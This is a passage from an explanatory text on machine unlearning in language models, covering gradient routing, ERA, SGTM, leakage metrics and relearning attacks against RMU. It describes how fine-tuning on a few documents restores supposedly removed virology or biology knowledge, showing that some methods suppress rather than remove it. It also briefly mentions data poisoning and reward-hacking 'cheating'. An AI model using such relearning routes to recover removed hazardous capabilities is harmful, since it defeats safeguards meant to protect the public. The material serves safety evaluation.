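where $I$ is the mutual information, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average loss of the probe. The right-hand side is a lower bound. Suppose the property is which of ten equally likely digits an image shows, which takes 3.32 bits to specify, and a probe's loss is 3.30 bits. The activations then contain at least 0.02 bits of information about the digit. They could also contain all 3.32, in a form that this probe can't use. A better probe raises the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest one available.

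In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers to hide demographic facts about the writers from an adversary, a second network that tried to predict those facts from the classifier's activations. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations did substantially better, because the text classifiers had learned to defeat one particular adversary.

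The digit experiment avoids the worst of this problem, because the encoder never trained against the certificate. The same decoder design also reconstructed 5–9 from the bottom half of the code, and 0–4 from the codes of other autoencoders, so it wasn't too weak in general. But the researchers used only one design, a three-layer network. The bottom half may still vary slightly from one 3 to another, and a decoder built to amplify small differences might use them. The result is good evidence about one decoder, so the name "certificate" is too strong.

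A probe's success is also ambiguous, because the probe itself may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from its own capacity. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they invented a *control task*, in which each word is given a random tag that stays the same in every context. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

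| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with a hidden layer does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence of whether ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe's score is better evidence, though that probe also memorised a good deal.

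Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a baseline for probing. Pimentel and colleagues object that a probe can only use information in the activations, so there is no real difference between the probe learning a task and the activations containing the relevant information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right, about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode information about random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations.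 This number changed less than accuracy did across ten probe settings.

A probe used to test localization needs two controls, a network that never saw the target data and a case where the information is known to be present. Unless the probe succeeds in the second case, its failure elsewhere means little. The digit experiment has both controls. Neither shows what an attacker could do by changing the network's parameters, so Cloud and colleagues tested language models by retraining them.

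### Removing trees from children's stories

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories written by another language model. The forget set was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about 20% of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers and routed forget tokens to them.

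The more typical a token was of the forget set, the more strongly they routed it. For "tree", which never occurs in the retain set, the original neurons had a mask of −0.75. For "bird", which is about four times as common in the forget stories as in the retain stories, the mask works out to about 0.27. Words like "the" had a mask of 1, so training on them updated all the weights as usual.

The negative mask might raise the forget loss by suppressing knowledge without removing it. During training, the new neurons learn to predict "tree" while the original neurons learn to predict it badly. Deleting the new neurons would then leave only the parts that work against predicting the word. Cloud and colleagues call this a tug of war and looked for signs of it. Compared with a model trained on no forget stories, the ablated model had a higher loss on unrouted forget tokens but a lower loss on routed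 ones. If the tug of war were the main cause of the higher forget loss, the loss should have risen most on the routed tokens. Cloud and colleagues describe these measurements as preliminary.

They also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but without routing. Deleting those neurons made almost no difference to either loss, so the routed model's rise in forget loss after ablation comes from routing rather than from simply losing 64 neurons per layer.

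The retraining test fine-tunes the model on 64 forget stories and records the lowest forget loss it reaches on other stories. That is a small attack, since 64 stories are less than a thousandth of the forget stories in the training data. The researchers compared ERA with three other methods:

- *Data filtering* trains a new model without the labelled forget stories. With complete labels, this is the filtered reference model.
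- *RMU*, the post-hoc method from the earlier experiments, starts from an ordinary model trained on all the stories.
- *DEMix plus ablation* trains separate modules for the two kinds of story and deletes the one for forget stories.

They varied the share of forget stories that had labels, because real developers can't label everything. Both routing and filtering treated unlabelled forget stories as retain data.

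| Forget stories labelled | Forget loss right after removal | After retraining on 64 stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some | ERA raises it more than filtering does; DEMix lowers it | ERA is more robust than filtering |
| All | RMU raises it most | Filtering is the most robust; ERA only matches RMU after correction for general damage |

With incomplete labels, filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training data, and the new model learns about trees from them. ERA does better. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, the tendency of the designated neurons to take over learning from unlabelled examples too. The advantage after retraining can be small. In the October version of the paper, with 60% of the forget stories labelled, the forget loss after retraining was 1.53 for ERA and 1.49 for filtering (both ±0.02). An ordinary model trained on all the stories had a forget loss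 of 1.47, only slightly lower than either.

A comparison with DEMix shows why it matters that the whole network takes part in every prediction. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced each feedforward layer of a language model (the part of a block that processes each token separately) with a set of "experts", one for each kind of text, such as medical papers or court opinions. During training, only the expert matching a document's label processes it, so the other experts neither affect the prediction nor learn from the document. A developer can later remove an expert to approximate a model that never saw that kind of text.

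This works less well when labels are missing. In the story experiment, the forget expert learned only from labelled forget stories, while the retain expert learned from everything else, including the unlabelled forget stories. The retain expert could not use any feature that the forget expert had already learned, so it had to learn about trees itself, and it had far more data to learn from. When the researchers deleted the forget expert and used the retain expert in its place, the forget loss fell at every level of labelling except 100%.

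At full labelling, ERA has to compete with a filtered model that has never seen a forget story, and it loses. By the standard of the reference model, its remaining parameters probably kept something about trees. The comparison with RMU depends on how one allows for general damage. After retraining, the ERA model has a higher forget loss than the RMU model, which looks like better removal. But routing also makes the model worse at predicting stories of every kind. The researchers therefore subtracted the forget loss that each model had before removal:

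$$\text{robust unlearning} = L_{\text{forget}}(\text{after removal and retraining}) - L_{\text{forget}}(\text{before removal})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a routed model's loss rises from 1.55 before ablation to 1.65 after retraining, and an RMU model's loss rises from 1.47 to 1.57. The routed model ends with the higher loss, but both losses rose by 0.10. The experiment gave a similar result, with ERA and RMU about equal on the corrected measure. Applying RMU to the ERA model after ablation worked better than either method alone.

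The October version compared losses without this correction. It found the ERA model almost as hard to retrain as the filtered model, while RMU lost its effect within a single batch of data. The corrected comparison is fairer but may still favor ERA, because it corrects for harm from routing during training but not for general harm from the deletion.

That harm is easy to see in the models' writing. The researchers published the first two stories that each model produced from a prompt about a big oak tree. The filtered model writes fluently but misuses the word "oak". In one of its stories, the oak is called Bob and goes to a shop to buy thread. The ERA model continues with "So one day it got a yummy" and soon stops producing grammatical sentences. It makes similar mistakes in stories about a girl called Lily, which have nothing to do with trees. In the October version, ERA's loss was 1.67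 on retain stories, compared with 1.59 for an ordinary model, and 1.91 on forget stories, compared with 1.47. Most of the rise on forget stories is therefore specific to them, but some of it is general. The general harm was negligible when the forget set made up 5% of the training data instead of a fifth.

These results support choosing ERA over filtering mainly when some labels are missing. If all the labels are correct, they give a developer little reason to prefer ERA, except that the developer can keep the full model for some users.

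### Virology and the two-example attack

The third experiment applied the method to a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and used about half of the biology documents that accompany the WMDP questions as a forget set during training. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. All other tokens in the biology documents trained the whole network.

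After training, they deleted the 640 designated neurons. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on FineWeb-Edu, without restoring the deleted neurons. Finally, they retrained it for 20 steps on two biology documents and recorded the lowest loss on other biology documents. The table gives the losses, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Test text | Original model | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
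| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology documents | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology documents, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Right after the deletion, the loss rose more on general text than on biology. These losses are very weak evidence about which knowledge the designated neurons held, because deleting them had broken the whole model. Ordinary text had also trained those neurons, and other layers had come to rely on their output. Without it, the model gave the right next token about a seventh of its former probability.

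The comparison after repair is more informative, because the repair let the remaining parameters adjust to the loss of the neurons, which helps with any kind of text. If the designated neurons had contained nothing special about virology, the losses on general text and biology should have recovered to about the same extent. The loss on general text recovered almost completely, and the model gave the right token only about 3% less probability than before the deletion. On biology it gave about 17% less. The gap hardly changed when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, which suggests that the model had lost some knowledge of the wider subject as well as becoming less likely to predict those words.

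Part of the gap may have another explanation. The repair used FineWeb-Edu, the same text on which the model recovered, and a model repaired on web pages would be expected to recover better on web pages than on technical biology papers. A control would be to delete the same neurons from an ordinary model of the same size, repair it in the same way, and see whether a gap appears there too. The story experiment had a control of this kind, but the virology experiment had neither this control nor a filtered reference model.

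A later rerun partly addresses this. The researchers retrained the ablated model on its original mixture of training data, which includes biology documents, and repeated this 12 times with different samples. The loss on general text returned almost to its original level, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above its original level. This somewhat strengthens the evidence for localization, though the effect is smaller than the original figure of 0.182.

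The retraining was a very weak attack. It comes from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024). After unlearning biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B, they trained the model up to 20 times on two random documents from the forget set and recorded its best score on the WMDP questions. Retraining raised scores by an average of 15.7 percentage points. For the ordinary unlearning methods, it closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, retraining raised biology accuracy from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the original model's 62.5%.

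Two documents can't teach a model biology, so a recovery of that size is strong evidence that the model still had the knowledge. This makes the attack good at detecting shallow suppression. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because recovering it may take more than two documents. Repeating the same two documents also encourages the model to memorise them, which may not lower its loss on other documents.

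The repair and the attack in the virology experiment used very different amounts of data. The repair used about 4.2 million tokens of general text (32 steps of 128 sequences, each with 1,024 tokens). If each of the two biology documents filled one sequence of the same length, the attack used about 2,000 distinct tokens. It is hard to conclude that virology was more difficult to restore than general knowledge when the researchers used so much less data to restore it. They also published no loss for the model after repair but before retraining, so readers can't tell whether the two documents helped at all.

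Researchers now use stronger attacks, such as the held-out-facts test that Xiao and colleagues ran with 80% of the forget set. *RepSelect* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, tunes the learning rate so that relearning levels off within ten passes through the data, and reports the worst result. A model that needs a few hundred documents to relearn virology could easily pass the two-example test, but it would fail against an attacker who had those documents.

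## Measuring leakage in training tokens when Spanish is removed

A forget loss is hard to interpret as an amount of knowledge. In the tree-story experiment, the forget losses of the routed and filtered models differed by 0.04 after retraining, but a developer can't tell from that how many stories' worth of knowledge separates them. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues proposed converting the loss into training tokens. Their leakage metric estimates how many tokens of forget data an ordinary model would need to train on to match the ablated model's loss on the forget set.

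The researchers tested the method by removing Spanish. The training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories, plus a Spanish translation of every story by Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. English was the retain set and Spanish the forget set. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could hide the labels on any share of the Spanish stories and measure the effect. The English stories came to 466 million tokens and the Spanish to 718 million, because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. The main model had 64 million parameters and was trained on the whole collection once.

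### Three treatments for three kinds of data

The training method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is a version of gradient routing. In each of the model's 12 blocks, it assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units to Spanish. That is one thirty-second of the weights in each block and just under 2% of the whole model. Much of the rest is the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Training on either language could update this table without restriction, because many Spanish tokens never occur in the English stories.

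Each training example received one of three treatments, depending on its label.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled Spanish | Whole network | Gradients of the remaining parameters set to zero | Designated, plus the embedding table |
| Labelled English | Designated parameters set to zero | Ordinary | Remaining |
| Unlabelled, either language | Whole network | Ordinary | All |

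The treatment of labelled English prepares the model for ablation, because the remaining parameters have to predict English by themselves and so learn not to rely on the designated ones. It also stops the designated parameters from learning from this text, because the gradient of each one is a product that includes an activation or another weight that is now zero.

When the researchers labelled all the Spanish correctly, they labelled only a quarter of the English. They left the rest unlabelled to represent text that a classifier is unsure about. To imitate a classifier that misses some of the text to be removed, they moved a chosen share of the Spanish into the unlabelled group. Training on those Spanish stories then updated every parameter, as in ordinary training.

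### Why the position of the mask matters

Cloud and colleagues' original method blocks the gradient at an activation. SGTM computes every gradient as usual, then erases those for the remaining parameters just before the update. The two methods therefore differ in which gradients they let through.

The numbers here are invented and describe a single hidden unit outside the designated set. The unit receives an input of 1 through a weight of 2, so its activation is 2, which it passes on through an output weight of 0.5. On a Spanish example, the gradient arriving from the later layers is 0.1. The table gives the gradient that reaches each place.

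| Gradient reaching | Ordinary training | Mask on the activation | Mask on the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unit's output weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The unit's input weight | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier layers, through this unit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gradient of the output weight is the incoming gradient of 0.1 times the activation of 2. It doesn't pass through the masked activation, so the mask can't stop it, and the output weight learns from labelled Spanish. The same thing happens to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs in the attention layers. SGTM also masks every layer, which the original method did not.

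The last row of the table concerns the quality of training. The gradient for designated parameters in earlier layers should reflect how their output affects the final prediction, and part of that effect runs through ordinary units in later layers. A mask on the activation removes this part of the gradient, so the designated parameters train on a distorted one, whereas a mask on the parameters leaves the gradient intact.

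A comparison on another dataset supports this account of the leak. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they also tried a version of SGTM that let forget data update the output weights. This version reached a lower loss on general text than full SGTM, but at any given level of general ability it had forgotten less biology than full SGTM, and less even than data filtering. Since it still masked parameters rather than activations, the output weights are a likely route for the leak.

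On the Spanish task, SGTM had a higher forget loss and a lower retain loss than the original method at every level of missing labels. Filtering gave a lower retain loss than SGTM, but its forget loss dropped quickly once a few Spanish stories escaped the filter. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM came close to the forget loss of a perfectly filtered model. It lost some English ability, with a final retain loss about equal to the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

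The researchers also varied how often the classifier made the opposite mistake, labeling English stories as Spanish. SGTM had a higher forget loss than filtering at most error rates, as long as the classifier missed some of the Spanish, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. SGTM reduced English performance most when the classifier was accurate, which is also when filtering works well.

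### From a loss to a number of tokens

To measure leakage, the researchers first trained a series of models without masking or deletion, each on all of the English data and a different amount of Spanish. Holding the English constant matters because a model that is better at English may also predict Spanish slightly better. Plotting Spanish loss against the number of Spanish training tokens gives a falling curve.

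They then took a model trained with SGTM, ablated its designated parameters and found the point on the curve with the same Spanish loss. If $n^*$ is the number of Spanish tokens at that point and $U$ is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model read, then

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{n^*}{U}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{ordinary}}(n^*) = L_{\text{ablated}}$$

In their worked example, 20% of the Spanish had no label, which makes $U$ about 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. So

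$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For every 150 or so unlabelled Spanish tokens in its training data, the model kept about as much usable Spanish as an ordinary model learns from one Spanish token.

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Filtering means discarding the labelled Spanish and training an ordinary model on everything else, including the $U$ Spanish tokens that the filter missed. That model is the point on the curve at $n = U$, so its leakage is $U/U = 1$. A leakage below 1 therefore means that the ablated model predicts Spanish less well than a model trained on data from the same imperfect filter.

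For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. At 40%, the model trains on about 287 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. A leakage of 0.02 would then make it equivalent to an ordinary model trained on 5.7 million Spanish tokens, less than 1% of all the Spanish.

The researchers could not train an ordinary model for every possible number of tokens, so they drew a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model has a Spanish loss of 5.0 after 500,000 Spanish tokens and 4.0 after 2 million. An ablated model with a loss of 4.6 is four tenths of the way down, so

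$$n^* = 500{,}000 + 0.4 \times 1{,}500{,}000 = 1{,}100{,}000$$

With 144 million unlabelled tokens, leakage is 0.0076. Learning curves usually flatten as they fall, so the real curve lies below the straight line and reaches 4.6 after fewer tokens. Using the straight line therefore tends to overstate leakage slightly.

### What the ratio can miss

Other sources of error make leakage look lower than it is. The metric uses only the Spanish loss after ablation, so anything that raises that loss lowers measured leakage, even if the remaining parameters contain just as much Spanish. In the invented example, suppose deleting the designated parameters disturbs the later layers and adds 0.2 to the loss. The model now matches an ordinary one at 800,000 tokens instead of 1.1 million, so measured leakage falls by 27% although the remaining parameters hold as much Spanish as before.

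SGTM's training gives reason to expect some damage of this kind. It trains the remaining parameters to process labelled English without the designated ones, but never trains them to process Spanish that way. They learn from unlabelled Spanish only while the designated parameters are switched on. After ablation, a layer that could use that knowledge may receive unfamiliar inputs and fail to express it. The matching ordinary model does not have this problem because all of its parameters are still in place.

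Shilov and colleagues adjusted the output scores to offset part of this damage when they measured their other Spanish losses. They left this correction out of the leakage measurements to avoid choosing more settings and to make results easier to compare across model sizes. Uncorrected losses can be too high after ablation, so the published leakage values may be too low. The paper reports no corrected leakage values, so the size of any error is unknown.

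A relearning attack could check whether the ablated model has hidden Spanish knowledge. If it relearned Spanish much faster than the ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, the leakage estimate would probably be too low. The researchers ran their relearning attack on the biology model, not on the Spanish-ablated one.

Leakage is also undefined when labelling is perfect, because $U$ is then zero. Yet the ablated model may have learned some Spanish even then, since labelled Spanish updates the embedding table, which ablation does not change. This learning is counted as if it came from the unlabelled stories. If the table supplied the equivalent of 100,000 tokens regardless of how many labels were missing, it would add 0.014 to leakage with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled (about 7.2 million tokens), but only 0.0003 with 40% unlabelled. When few labels are missing, leakage could therefore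 come largely from labelled Spanish.

The leakage calculation would also have no solution if ablation raised the Spanish loss above that of an ordinary model trained only on English, because no point on the curve would match. Recording a leakage of zero in this case would be misleading, since the high loss would be better evidence of damage than of clean removal.

The metric also takes a lot of compute, because each point on the curve requires training a new model on all of the English data, and each model size needs its own curve. A developer with enough compute to do this for a large model could also train a filtered reference model, and might learn more from that. The metric is more practical as a research tool for small models, where the results might indicate how a method will behave at larger sizes.

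The leakage values also apply to only one kind of labelling error. The researchers deliberately left a chosen percentage of the Spanish unlabelled, so the unlabelled stories resembled the labelled ones. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. A virology classifier might recognise research papers but overlook forum posts that describe the same procedures in informal language, and features learned from the papers might not help with the posts. Roland and colleagues list errors that are non-random or depend on the data as an open question for this family of methods.

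### Leakage in larger models

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Leakage fell as the models grew, at every level of missing labels. They present this as encouraging for larger models and contrast it with filtering. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, suggests that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow. A larger model may therefore need a more accurate filter.

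However, several things changed along with the number of parameters. The table lists the main ones, with percentages calculated from the published model dimensions.

| Parameters | Designated share of hidden units | Share of all parameters in the embedding table | Training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | 12.5% | 83% | 3,989 |
| 18 million | 6.3% | 72% | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 4.2% | 57% | 17,484 |
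| 64 million | 3.1% | 40% | 33,120 |

The designated part had 64 hidden units and one head in every model, so its share of each block shrank as the blocks grew. Leakage fell even though a smaller designated share might be expected to increase it.

Some of the fall in leakage in the larger models may have come from the embedding table's shrinking share of the parameters. The table was unprotected, meaning that all of its parameters could learn from both labelled and unlabelled Spanish. It contained 83% of the parameters in the smallest model and 40% in the largest. The larger models also trained for longer, which gave the designated parameters more time to specialise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but repeating it with the embedding table divided between the two languages would be one way to do so.

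The ratio can also fall while the amount of leaked knowledge stays constant or grows. The training data grew about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, so $U$ grew about eightfold at any given percentage of missing labels. Leakage would have to fall to an eighth of its value to keep $n^*$ the same. This makes little practical difference for Spanish, but a developer removing instructions on making a pathogen would care more about the equivalent number of tokens than about the ratio, because an attacker benefits from whatever the model knows, however much data it took to learn it.

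### Absorption

The masks alone can't explain a leakage below 0.02, because unlabelled Spanish updates every parameter in the network. Something must keep most of that knowledge out of the remaining parameters, or at least out of their output after ablation. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced gradient routing, proposed an explanation they called absorption in the same work.

By their account, labelled examples first build useful features in the designated parameters. Those features then help predict related unlabelled examples. Because these examples then produce little error, training on them does little to build the same features in the rest of the network.

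The designated parameters could weaken the error signal that the remaining parameters receive from Spanish text. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct next token's output score is the token's predicted probability minus 1. If the model gives the correct Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the gradient has a size of 0.99. If the designated parameters have already raised that probability to 0.9, the gradient has a size of 0.1, so the remaining parameters receive a signal about a tenth as strong. This requires the designated parameters to help predict unlabelled text, which they don't do in DEMix.

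Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that labelling a single word can lead a model to represent related words in the same place. They trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Its layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers. Wherever the next word was "California", the researchers let the gradient through only the first number in that list, in 13 of the 20 layers. After training, they looked for the words whose output weights were most closely aligned with that number. "California" and its variants came first, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", none of which the researchers had routed. But related words tend to have similar output weights in any language model, which could explain why these words also aligned with the number. The experiment shows that a concept can be concentrated in a chosen place, but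 not whether the rest of the model learned less of it.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, distinguish two easily confused effects, which they call inoculation and absorption. In inoculation, the designated parameters already make an unlabelled example likely, so the example causes a smaller update to the remaining parameters. In absorption, a smaller share of each update goes to the remaining parameters because the update strengthens existing features in the designated ones. Cloud and colleagues' account emphasizes reduced prediction error and covers much of what Ward and colleagues would call inoculation.

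Inoculation and absorption both lower leakage, so the metric can't distinguish them, but they would affect gradients on Spanish text differently. Pure inoculation would shrink the gradients of all the parameters, while absorption would make the designated parameters' gradients larger relative to the rest.

### Evidence from gradient norms

Shilov and colleagues looked for that shift in a model trained with SGTM. They passed Spanish and English test stories through the model without any masks, treating them all as unlabelled, and recorded the gradients. For each story and each group of parameters $\theta$, they computed

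$$\text{relative gradient norm} = \frac{|\nabla_\theta L|}{|\theta|}$$

The norm, written with vertical bars, is the overall size of a list of numbers. Dividing by the size of the parameters accounts for one group being much larger than the other.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the remaining ones, and English stories did the opposite. The designated parameters also received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English. The researchers conclude that this confirms absorption, in which labelled examples first make the designated parameters specialise, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly updates those parameters and makes them specialise further.

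The result for the remaining parameters fits less well. They received gradients of similar size from both languages, with English only slightly ahead, but Spanish should barely affect them if almost none of it leaks in. The researchers note this discrepancy and suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

A short calculation makes their suggestion more precise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the intact model's Spanish loss with respect to the remaining parameters, and let $h$ be the gradient of the ablated model's Spanish loss with respect to those same parameters. An ordinary training step moves the remaining parameters by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the ablated model's loss then changes by approximately

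$$\Delta L_{\text{ablated}} \approx -\eta \, (g \cdot h)$$

The product $g \cdot h$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. A large gradient can therefore leak almost nothing if it changes the remaining parameters in ways that help only while the designated ones are present. That would reconcile the leakage values with the gradient norms. Suppression would also remain possible, because knowledge that helps only alongside the designated parameters might become usable again after a small repair. Measuring $g \cdot h$ during training would test this explanation directly.

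The comparison between the two groups of parameters also depends on whether gradients are measured in absolute terms or relative to the parameters' norm. Suppose the designated parameters have a norm of 10 and a gradient of 0.2, while the remaining parameters have a norm of 100 and a gradient of 1. The relative gradient is 0.02 for the designated group and 0.01 for the remaining group, but the remaining group's absolute gradient is five times as large. A larger gradient also need not mean a larger update, because the researchers trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Comparing Spanish with English within the designated parameters avoids the problem of choosing between absolute and relative gradients, and is the strongest part of the evidence.

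The test is also limited because its model had trained with perfect labels. Its gradients therefore show which parameters unlabelled Spanish would update after the designated parameters had specialised on all the Spanish data. In the leakage experiments, unlabelled Spanish was present from the first step and could have shaped the remaining parameters before any specialisation. Gradients recorded throughout one of those runs would be more informative.

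The evidence since then is mixed. Roland and colleagues found that routing also beat filtering in much larger training runs with half of the labels missing. They attribute the advantage to absorption but say they have not investigated it directly. Ward and colleagues, who used gradient routing to remove cheating learned through reinforcement learning, report that gradient norms in their toy experiments did not differ strongly between designated and other parameters. They call their evidence for absorption weak. They also describe these runs as exploratory and published no measurements from them, so the result casts doubt on absorption but does not refute it.

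The two settings also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shilov and colleagues trained a whole network from random weights, on two languages that use largely different words. Ward and colleagues added two small, equal-sized sets of new neurons to a frozen pretrained model. Many of the features needed for cheating may already have existed in the frozen weights, so neither set of new neurons had to learn them. Honest and dishonest answers to the same question also have far more in common than a Spanish story and an English one, so their gradients would be more similar.

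## Relearning biology after its parameters are deleted

A relearning attack is a useful second check because the leakage ratio can miss hidden knowledge. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore that knowledge.

### The model and the two filters

The model had 254 million parameters in 16 blocks and was trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or roughly 140 million.

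They trained the model with SGTM, the masking method from the Spanish experiment, and designated one attention head and 64 hidden units in each block for biology. That comes to about 4.2 million parameters, less than 2% of the model. Labelled biology articles could update only these parameters, because this time the researchers also protected the embedding table. They labelled a tenth of the other articles as retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

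The experiment included no artificial labelling errors because the real labels were already imperfect. Each article has only one topic label, even if it covers several topics. An article on malaria might be labelled as medicine and one on fertiliser as chemistry, though both contain some biology.

For comparison, the researchers trained two models on filtered data. The *weak filter* discarded only the articles labelled as biology. The *strict filter* also discarded those labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the other models, so their training repeated the remaining articles more often.

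Both filtered models are imperfect references. The weak filter leaves in medical articles, from which the model can still learn biology. The strict filter removes most of that text, but it also removes a lot of chemistry and medicine that has little to do with biology. A model trained on less chemistry may learn biology more slowly, even if it starts at the same level in biology.

### The attack

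The relearning attack works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model of the same design on all the articles and record its loss on held-out biology articles. This loss is the target.
2. Fine-tune all the parameters of the model under test on an equal mix of biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step.
3. Count the steps until the model's biology loss falls to the target.

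The other half of the mix preserves the model's general abilities while it learns biology, and also repairs general damage from the deletion. The deleted weights should stay at zero throughout, so any relearning has to happen in the remaining parameters. They should stay at zero for the same reason that labelled English couldn't train them in the Spanish experiment.

One step of this attack uses over a hundred times as much biology text as the whole two-document attack in the virology experiment. That is enough to teach a model biology from scratch, so the step counts need to be compared with those of the filtered models.

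The researchers also attacked an ordinary model that had unlearned biology through RMU. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU, which fine-tunes a few layers to minimise

$$\lVert a'_{\text{forget}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a'_{\text{retain}} - a_{\text{retain}} \rVert^2$$

where $a'$ stands for the new activations at one layer, $a$ for the original ones, $u$ for a fixed random direction, $c$ for a large number and $\alpha$ for the weight on preserving everything else.

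| Model | Steps to reach the target | Biology tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The published batch size and number of steps imply that the ordinary model was trained on about 190 million tokens of biology. The RMU model needed 7% of that to catch up, while the strict-filter and SGTM models needed about half. The weak-filter model had already learned some biology from other articles, yet it still needed more than six times as much text as the RMU model. The RMU model must therefore have kept most of its biology knowledge.

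The 25-step gap between SGTM and the weak filter is too small to mean much. All four step counts are multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers checked the loss at intervals, so the gap may be a single interval.

### RMU passed other tests

Li and colleagues had tested RMU in two other ways on larger models. They trained linear probes on the activations of every layer to pick the right answer to questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the answers. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They nonetheless suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

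The relearning result supports that suspicion. In the Wikipedia experiment, RMU ran for 250 steps on four texts at a time and changed only the feedforward weights in three of the 16 blocks, about a tenth of the model. The rest of the weights kept the values they had before unlearning.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found the same ranking of methods but a less consistent gap. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They compared RMU with three filters. One discarded whole documents, one let the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, and one hid the medical tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model, using the learning rate that required the fewest steps.

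At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, the second model 3 times as much and the third 13 times as much. Document filtering is the closest match to the weak filter, for which the ratio was more than 6. The ratio between RMU and filtering clearly depends on more than the two methods, but the experiments differed in subject, size, classifier and attack, so it's hard to tell what caused the difference.

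Rathi and Radford also found that RMU left the model with a much higher loss on medical text than filtering did, but that this loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Ranking the methods by loss on medical text right after removal would have put RMU first, even though it was the least durable.

A model trained with SGTM relearns biology no faster than one trained on filtered data, a much better result than RMU's. This is good evidence against a large store of hidden biology knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, because relearning can be slow for other reasons. For example, *DETER* (2026) describes training updates intended to make a subject harder to learn later, without setting aside or deleting any parameters.

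### Checking that the result isn't just damage

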